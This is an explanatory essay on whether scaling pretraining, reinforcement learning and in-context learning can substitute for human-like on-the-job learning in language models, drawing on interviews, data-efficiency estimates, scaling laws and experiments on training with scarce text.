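# Can scaled-up pretraining, in-context learning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data substitute for human-like online learning?

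## What human-like online learning is, and what would count as a substitute

Online learning is learning from experience as it arrives, during a task, and keeping what was learned for later use. People do this all the time, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly do not. A developer trains the model on a vast body of data and releases it, and after that, using the model doesn't change it.

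Since mid-2025, AI researchers and forecasters have argued about how much this matters. Supporters of the substitution view expect that scaling up present methods (more computing power, broader training, longer inputs, machine-generated practice material) can substitute for human-like online learning in most important domains. Supporters of the new-mechanism view think human-like learning needs a process that present methods lack and scaling will not supply.

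### An editor's first six months

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast on AI, based much of his case on the people who edit his videos. A new editor knows how to cut video but doesn't yet have a feel for the audience or for what Patel finds exciting. Over some months, the editor notices small things, thinks about what was well received, and changes how they work. Nobody designs a training exercise for each part of the job. Patel claims that people are useful at work mainly because they can learn this way, and less because of raw intelligence.

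Patel had also tried using language models for parts of the work. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and co-write essays, and he scored the models five out of ten. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he gave them maybe seven out of ten for picking clips. These scores are one user's impressions, but his complaint had not changed. He still hired people because he had no way to help the model get better at the job.

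Models do improve within a session. When Patel drafts an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good. The improvement is lost when the session ends. The user can write the lessons down as instructions for the next session, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played either.

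In response to the editor case, Amodei told Patel that he expects a system that would replace the six months of experience with a long stretch of reading at the start. It would take control of a computer, go through the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people say online about the show, question Patel and his staff, "and from that, do the job".

Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. This is a good test for success because a system could pass it without learning in anything like the way a human does.

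However, the amount of hidden labour needed to pass should also matter. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recounts a dinner where a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and easy to train for. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains a hundred such judgements, so building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved. If engineers have to build one for each small task, the engineers are supplying the on-the-job learning.

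### What changes when a model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are the numbers that determine which token it treats as likely to come next; Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts from random weights and runs through a huge body of text. At each position $t$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns some probability to the token that actually follows, and the training program nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that probability higher:

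$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and in practice the program averages over large batches of text before each step.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and changes the same weights using a different rule. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. When software can do the grading, for example by checking whether code passes its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

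After training, $\theta$ stays fixed, and only the material to the right of the bar changes: the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the number of tokens that fit there. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, puts it at one to two million for several products. Models can adapt a good deal to this material, which researchers call in-context learning, but the adaptation doesn't change $\theta$ and is lost when the session ends. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is drawing on a separate database of notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the models' condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient can no longer form lasting memories.

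The missing ability is usually called continual learning. In the broad sense, this means that a system gains competence after release through lasting updates to its weights, stored notes or tools. Patel's summer 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, uses the term only for updates to the weights. Some of the disagreement is only about this word, because a system with fixed weights and excellent notes is a continual learner in the broad sense but not in Patel's.

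Developers don't just leave the training program running, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites the weights that supported earlier abilities. Khurram Javed, a reinforcement learning researcher, explained in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knew. Companies that do learn from use avoid this by pooling data from many users into one update. There are also reasons to keep weights frozen. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach a constantly updating model to be racist, and quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that earlier safety tests might no longer hold for a model that has changed since. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that developers had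 easier gains to make elsewhere.

### Four abilities that can come apart

An editor who gets good at the job is doing several things at once, and current systems do some of them quite well.

Sample efficiency describes how little data or real experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. People are far more sample-efficient than pretraining, since they can learn from a few months of edits, a tiny sample next to the trillions of tokens that go into pretraining. Within a session, though, a model can pick up a pattern from a handful of examples. So a model's sample efficiency is much higher when it learns from its context than when training sets its weights.

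Feedback at work also mostly arrives without labels. A host says that a passage drags, or says nothing and looks bored. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed a teenager learning to drive. No one gives the teenager a score. Sutskever says the teenager has a built-in sense of how well things are going, which he identifies with what reinforcement learning calls a value function, and can drive after about ten hours. Greenblatt says models are weak at the corresponding skill, self-verification, because they are worse than people at telling whether their own work was good, especially once training pushes them to earn their own approval.

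Keeping what one has learned is another separate ability, and so is keeping it without losing old skills. People do lose old skills. The Transformer piece gives the example of its author, who passed calculus twelve years earlier and would now fail it, but that loss was gradual. Keeping everything isn't ideal either. Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the body is, and with it the ability to walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, as the brain gives up something that had been true for decades and builds a replacement.

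In-context learning needs few examples and leaves old skills intact, but the model keeps nothing it learned after the session ends. The weights of Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, do change with use, but by Patel's account it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all giving the same simple signal of whether the user accepted an edit. Someone teaching a model one particular job has too little data for that approach, and models learn well from little data only in context, where the learning doesn't last. Models still lack the combination of all four abilities, so a claim to have "solved" one of them doesn't mean that a model can learn on the job as people do.

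### What each side claims

The substitution view has a weak and a strong form, and Amodei stated both to Patel in February 2026. The weak form is that models without human-like online learning are enough for most of the economic value. Amodei said current technology is enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. The strong form is that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI that equals or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any interface a digital worker uses. He was less sure of this and said gaps might remain. He considers continual learning probably not essential, but Anthropic is working on it, and he thought it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

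Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped and a model starts from random numbers. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, models need so much data because they start from nothing. Before criticising the laboratories' bet, Patel gives the economic argument for it: a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how quickly the model learns within a session. If new employees take six months to become productive, perhaps six months of material will one day fit in the context window.

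Others had taken similar positions earlier. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his 2025 reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Transformer quotes him as expecting that scaling will yield something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free", which is about the strongest version of the strong form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that models would still transform the world even if they lacked continual learning and stayed near current levels.

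The new-mechanism view also has a moderate and a radical version. On the moderate version, today's models lack a way to turn scarce personal experience into lasting skill, but researchers can add one to existing systems. Patel now holds this view, though his position has shifted. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and saw no obvious way to fit it into language models. In December he argued that if a human-like learner were close, training models on verifiable tasks was a doomed approach, though he now expected continual learning to arrive gradually. By the summer of 2026 he saw that same training as what makes a model competent enough to go out and get experience, and he thought several techniques for moving the lessons of a session into the weights ought to work. He still holds that the lessons must get into the weights.

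The radical version of this view is that language models are the wrong place to start. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, defended it against Patel in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Patel proposed that imitating human text gives a model a useful first guess, which experience can then correct. Sutton disagreed, saying that a first guess has to be about something, and that a system without a goal has no standard for judging an action right or wrong. He also cited what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much larger than any agent that no one can build in beforehand what a worker will need to know about particular clients and colleagues. Javed, now his business partner, sounds milder and says they don't object to any amount of pretraining, only to stopping there. But he doubts that anyone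 could add their algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it is learning everything else.

Sutskever rejects the strong substitution claim but grants a good part of the weak one. He thinks present methods will go some distance "and then peter out", though he expects companies using them to earn "stupendous" revenue. He also thinks models generalise dramatically worse than people for some fundamental reason, which he has ideas about but declines to discuss. His argument bears directly on Amodei's appeal to evolution. Sutskever told Patel that inheritance might explain why people see and move so well, but that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and our ancestors did neither. He thinks this points to a better learning algorithm.

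Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more narrowly in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that if a language model system did learn continually, the learning would come from code that gathers data and keeps adjusting weights, not from imitation.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether models learn as well as people is less disputed than the volume of argument suggests. Amodei grants "an actual sample efficiency difference", Sutskever says people are plainly the better learners, and Andrew Lampinen still puts humans ahead in his May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Evidence that a model learns more slowly than a person therefore does little to weaken the substitution view, because its defenders mostly concede the point.

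The two sides disagree about whether models need to learn on the job. Amodei's best evidence is programming, where he hears few complaints that the model hasn't been at the company for a year. The model reads the codebase and gets to work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because its memory is written down in the code, which is true of few other jobs. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if reading the code replaces months of settling in, then context can replace learning on the job. Both can be right about programming. It is still unclear how much other work is written down, or could be.

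What counts as a substitute also depends on what one is trying to build. Sutskever objects to picturing advanced AI as a finished mind that can already do every job, since no human can do that. He would rather have something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. Someone who wants the finished mind can hope to cover the jobs in advance, but a substitute for learning makes little sense if the ability to learn is the goal.

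The remaining question is whether AI built with present methods could invent online learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted much of Patel's June 2025 essay but still expected online learning years sooner than Patel did, because he thinks AI that programs better than any human will speed up all other research, including research on online learning. Greenblatt likewise guessed that AI research would be fully automated before any system learned as efficiently as the best humans. Patel finds this "super implausible" because people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the AI researcher expected to solve it would lack a child's basic learning abilities. He adds that the laboratories don't act as if they believed it, since automating an AI researcher doesn't require training a model on PowerPoint. But a laboratory could believe it and still want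 a product to sell in the meantime. Patel's main objection depends on whether AI research takes months of accumulated experience to do well, or is more like programming, where most of what a newcomer needs is already written down.

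## How much more data models need than people, and whether larger models close the gap

Amodei and Sutskever both accept that people learn from less data than models do. How much less matters to the substitution view, because a developer can make up for a tenfold gap by spending more much more easily than it can for a hundred-thousandfold gap.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel supposes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, that comes to

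$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words.}$$

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. His summary, "close to a million fold", would require about 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range but well above the sizes developers have published. Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout had the largest corpus that an essayist on the forum LessWrong listed in 2026, at 40 trillion tokens, or 200,000 times Patel's count for a person.

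The estimate of how much language people hear is also rough. A word is often more than one token, which shrinks the ratio a little. But the essayist cites research suggesting that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults, while Patel's rate gives almost twelve million, and using the lower figure would raise the ratio. Corrections like these change the result by a factor of a few, which hardly matters here.

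A bigger problem is that the ratio compares totals, not the data needed for the same skill, and a frontier model has read about far more subjects than any eighteen-year-old knows. A fairer test would give a model as many words as a child gets and measure what it can do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this. A model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) trained on 100 million tokens of web text, roughly the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard, and went through the text as many times as helped. The best version scored 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing gets 25%, and 55% on yes-or-no reading questions, where guessing gets 50%. So there is still a large gap at equal word counts, although this model learned only from text and a child has much more to learn from.

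### What evolution could have supplied

Amodei's answer, described in the previous section, is that pretraining gives models some of what evolution gave people. If so, the ratio includes all of the model's training but leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that came before the child's 200 million words.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have stored anything like a trained model in it. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 0.75, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the quantities that learning reduces), and that the brain's connections still have to form during life.

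This rules out babies being born with the equivalent of pretrained weights, but not Amodei's claim to Patel that people get many of their priors from evolution and that the brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. A wiring plan like that could be short and still greatly reduce the experience a person needs. But if evolution's contribution is that short, it looks a lot like a better learning procedure, which is what proponents of the new-mechanism view say models lack. Supporters of substitution then have to argue that extra data can make up for not having the procedure.

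The LessWrong essayist, who thinks most of the gap disappears on inspection, also says that "evolution" is not an explanation by itself, since whatever evolution supplied must do some specific job. One candidate is a built-in reward for curiosity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning agents hardly ever find any. Agents that are also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations later beat the standard human score on that game and the 56 others in the standard set. However, the essayist reports that Byrnes doubts reward functions explain much of the human advantage.

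Patel also replies that even if evolution accounts for the trillions of tokens in pretraining, it doesn't account for what comes afterwards. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but developers still need many experts to teach each new skill to a pretrained model. Sutskever makes the same kind of argument about mathematics and programming, which our ancestors never practised. The criticism is fair for training but less so for use, since a pretrained model can often work with an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

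### What the senses add

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a child's optic nerves carry 1.15 petabytes in the first four years, about 57 times the size of a 10-trillion-token text corpus. The LessWrong essayist reworked his calculation with lower numbers. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second for each nerve fibre, where LeCun assumed 80, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same scene. By age twelve this gives

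$$10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ bits/s} \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8 \text{ s}) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits.}$$

A 40-trillion-token corpus holds $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, at about 4 bits per token. By this count, the child has received fifteen times more data than the model.

Patel estimates that everything a person senses before adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The essayist's estimate, converted at 4 bits per token, is 600 trillion. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no standard way to convert a visual scene into tokens, and because most of what a person sees is almost the same as what they saw a moment earlier.

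Patel and Byrnes, commenting on the essay, answer the sensory argument by pointing to people who lack a sense. Byrnes recalls, without checking, that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of sensory data. Yet people born blind and deafblind people are basically as intelligent as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count for signing, which is a full language.

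Deafblind people are evidence against using bit counts to compare learners. Half a per cent of the essayist's figure is $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so even a deafblind child would receive only about thirteen times less data than the text corpus contains. That would be 200 times less than a sighted and hearing child receives, yet the two would differ little in intelligence. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people clever, and the ratio of raw quantities is also a poor guide to the difference between people and models. Byrnes adds that a fair table would include all the images and other visual data that developers train frontier models on.

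The remaining sensory argument is that children get a different kind of experience. The essayist notes that a child mostly knows what a thing is before learning its name, while a text-only model has to infer meanings from which words occur together. Blind and deafblind children have this advantage too, since they handle things and find out what happens. One reader of the essay added that people can seek out information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining mostly gets text that others wrote.

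### Learning to drive, like for like

Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He thinks this is at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even counting the sixteen years in which the teenager built up physical intuition. The LessWrong essayist reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system switched on. The essayist objects to comparing these miles with the hours of practice alone, because the teenager has also had almost two decades of something like pretraining.

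Byrnes accepts that objection and changes the test to meet it. Any existing general learning algorithm can first have the equivalent of eighteen years wandering around virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading. It then gets thirty hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

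The essayist's answer is partly about hardware. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the car's network is thousands of times smaller if one synapse counts as one parameter. That difference may well explain why the companies need so many miles, but it doesn't explain why nobody has passed Byrnes's test with a large model in a data centre and a simulated car. The essayist also gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing agent, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than thirty hours. The essayist concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, particularly for learning that carries over to new places. The essayist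 and Byrnes disagree mostly about how different those ideas will be from present methods and how much computing they will need.

### Games with the familiar cues removed

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) directly measured how much people rely on what they already know. Forty people played a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess, and finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game redrawn with meaningless textures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward took about 4 million inputs on either version. The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people on the original game, and about 600 times as many on the redrawn one.

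They then built a larger game, with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy, and changed its appearance to remove one kind of cue at a time. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
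| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Dummy blocks hiding the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

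General assumptions helped players more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the objects.

In the last version people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average presumably leaves out those who quit, so it understates the difficulty.

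Prior knowledge therefore made players at least eleven times faster. It probably doesn't explain the whole human advantage. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, the players' 20 minutes amount to some 60,000 inputs, while the agent took 4 million on a smaller and easier game. But these players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves them left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even after hundreds of attempts at an earlier version. The agent's algorithm also dates from 2017, and later ones such as EfficientZero V2 need much less play.

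The researchers also ran the agent on similarly altered versions of the small game. Removing the meanings of objects made no significant difference, because the agent had no prior knowledge of them. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same visual detectors everywhere on the screen and so has a built-in assumption about similarity. Engineers can supply some priors through a network's design, without any data.

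### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with the about 5 trillion parameters of a frontier model. One could hope that models ten or a hundred times larger would learn from as little data as people do.

A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, gives a way to check. As Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, state it, the law is

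$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, each seen once. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. $A$ and $B$ set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly those losses shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses.

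Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. At the best split, adding one per cent to $N$ and taking one per cent from $D$ leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter term is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the loss above $E$ comes to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. Now let $N$ grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and a smaller amount of data $D'$ gives the same loss as before when

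$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the saving is $1.82^{3.57}$, or about 8.5 times, which Patel rounds to ten. Qin and colleagues fitted quite different exponents to their own models, $\alpha = 0.283$ and $\beta = 0.435$, but these also give about 8.5.

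Expanding a model from Patel's 5 trillion parameters to the size of a brain, a twentyfold increase, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Even infinite size would only reduce the gap from 50,000–500,000 times as much data as a person needs to roughly 6,000–60,000 times. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

That conclusion is reasonable for the models used to fit the curve, but the formula describes only one kind of network, trained in one way, that sees each token once. A different network or training method could have different constants or a differently shaped curve. The formula also tracks average error in predicting text, and people don't learn by minimising that. So the calculation is good evidence that enlarging present models won't produce human sample efficiency, but it isn't evidence about what a different training method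 could do.

The formula also breaks down when text is scarce. Because it adds the two terms separately, it implies that extra data helps small and large models by exactly the same amount. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, going over the text repeatedly, and found that larger models lost more from having less text. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact:

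$$L - E = q^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad q = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $\rho$ sets how sharply the bottleneck switches from model size to data. When Xu and colleagues held back the 400-million-token runs and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. In their fitted formula, data still limits an infinitely large model, whose loss is $0.306 + 2.249\,U^{-0.125}$, with $U$ in billions. Halving the loss above the 0.306 floor would therefore take 256 times as many distinct tokens.

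### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Until recently, fresh text was plentiful, so developers had little reason to use it sparingly. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues and several other groups have studied how much a model can learn from a fixed body of text with unlimited computing power.

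The simplest method is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes through the data are nearly as good as fresh text, and that the gains from more passes soon fade. Qin and colleagues measured how fast they fade by estimating how much a repeated token helps compared with a fresh one. They found that the total benefit of repetition levels off. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula limits the benefit to that of adding fresh text about four times the size of the original dataset. For 7 billion parameters, the limit is about one and a half times. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters. If it holds, repetition helps the largest models least, which is a problem for anyone hoping to train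 very large models on little data.

Repeating text eventually fails because the model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues saw this when training on 200 million tokens, almost exactly Patel's count of the words a person meets by eighteen. With the usual settings, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one less than half its size. They fixed this with weight decay, a form of regularisation (methods that discourage memorising). It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Their largest models did best with about thirty times the usual weight decay, and at that setting larger models again did better than smaller ones.

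They then trained several models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their predictions. This method, called ensembling, worked better than making a single model bigger, possibly because each model picks up on different features of the text.

To express these gains as data savings, one asks how much more text the ordinary method would have needed to do as well.

| Method | Text used | Saving in trained models | Saving by fitted curves |
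|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |
| Repetition and an ensemble, further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times | not given |
| Hiding random input tokens, added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 200 to 400 million tokens | not given | about 1.3 times |

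Part of the 17.5-fold data saving in mathematics comes from comparing the ensemble with a model whose training settings suited the task poorly. Kim and colleagues started with an existing 3-billion-parameter model. After training on 4 billion tokens, their ensemble of eight averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. But nearly two fifths of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches (fewer examples averaged into each update), and the 73-billion-token model used the original settings. Xu and colleagues report that hiding some of the input raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by ten percentage points, but their baseline had scored 45%, worse than guessing.

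The largest data saving for pretraining from scratch comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public effort to get the most out of 100 million tokens. Q Labs says that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in all, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The ensemble has 180 parameters for every token of text, whereas the Chinchilla recipe would use one parameter for every twenty tokens.

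All these experiments are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs at up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect a roughly constant saving beyond that, although they call the fits noisy. Their saving also overlaps with the saving from larger models, because their baseline could already use as many parameters and passes over the data as helped. Even multiplying their 5.17 by the 8.5 from the scaling law would give a saving of only about 44 times, whereas the gap starts at 50,000 times.

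Byrnes doubts that repetition belongs in a comparison with people. People mostly take in nothing new while replaying a memory, so rehearsal uses time they could have spent on fresh experience. A model can go over its text sixteen times without missing anything new. He accepts that such tricks help an engineer who is short of data, but not that they make a model learn more like a brain.

The BabyLM Challenge approaches the question from the study of child language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) reports that researchers have competed since 2023 to train the best model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the stricter track. One entry listed in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reordered sentences by difficulty. The LessWrong essayist notes that putting easy material first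 brought little improvement in the challenge, though people often credit children's speed to a well-arranged curriculum. The main tracks score models on syntax, so a good result there would show that a model can learn grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not how much else it can learn from them.

### Better data or better algorithms

Patel thinks that models have improved in recent years mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he sees no clear sign that training has become much more sample-efficient. Part of his evidence is the industry that supplies the data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He reckons that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. A person could learn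 to polish a Word file with far less teaching.

Patel also cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that laggards can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy its training methods this way, so most of the improvement in models must come from data. But a leading model's answers reflect its training methods as well as its data, so a rival who trains on them gets some of the benefit of those methods without knowing what they are. Rivals can also learn the methods by hiring each other's staff and reading each other's papers.

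Amodei agrees with Patel that data is important. He told Patel that GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue it with a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do. In a 2017 document, Amodei had listed seven things that matter for progress, including computing power and the amount and breadth of the data, and he thought clever methods mattered little. He thinks training on many tasks can teach a model to generalise, so that developers don't need to cover the rest. Patel disagrees, because he thinks the experts' work shows that developers are still covering skills one at a time.

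Part of the dispute is over whether reinforcement learning counts as data or as an algorithm. Patel counts it as a way of making data, since the model produces many attempts and training keeps the good ones, but someone else could call it the most important new algorithm of the period. Whether algorithms can get more out of a fixed body of real text is a more definite question. Kim and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the method, and their experiments show that algorithms can help. They found that the usual amount of weight decay, a default carried over from a 2020 paper, was far too weak for scarce data. If correcting that one setting could double the value of the text, researchers had probably not been trying very hard to save data, and the slow progress Patel describes may have more to do with the low price of text than with a limit on the method.

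## In-context learning as a replacement for months on the job

None of the methods above brings training close to human sample efficiency, so the substitution view depends heavily on what a model can learn from its context after training. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. To replace an editor's first six months on the job, a model would have to hold six months of experience in its context at an acceptable cost and still learn well from it.

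### How a model with fixed weights adapts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama 3 70B has 80). Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer revises it. In the attention part of a layer, the model multiplies the vector by fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It stores the key and the value in what engineers call the KV cache. When a later token arrives, the model compares that token's query with all the stored keys and uses the results to mix the stored values:

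$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value stored for token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The fractions $a_{t,i}$ add up to one, and the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most to the mixture $o_t$. The model multiplies $o_t$ by one more fixed matrix and adds the result to the vector for token $t$. After the last layer, it turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

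Suppose the instructions at the start of a session include a note that the host hates jump cuts. When the model later drafts an edit, the queries for tokens about cutting can match the keys from that note, and the corresponding values make the model less likely to suggest a jump cut. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so the model can also combine several remarks. The weights don't change during the session, so deleting the note removes its effect.

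*Nested Learning* (2025) traces the definition of in-context learning to Brown and colleagues' 2020 work on GPT-3. Pretraining on ordinary text rewards this ability without targeting it separately, because a model predicts the next token better if it uses the earlier ones. For example, a story keeps using the names it has introduced, and a table keeps its format.

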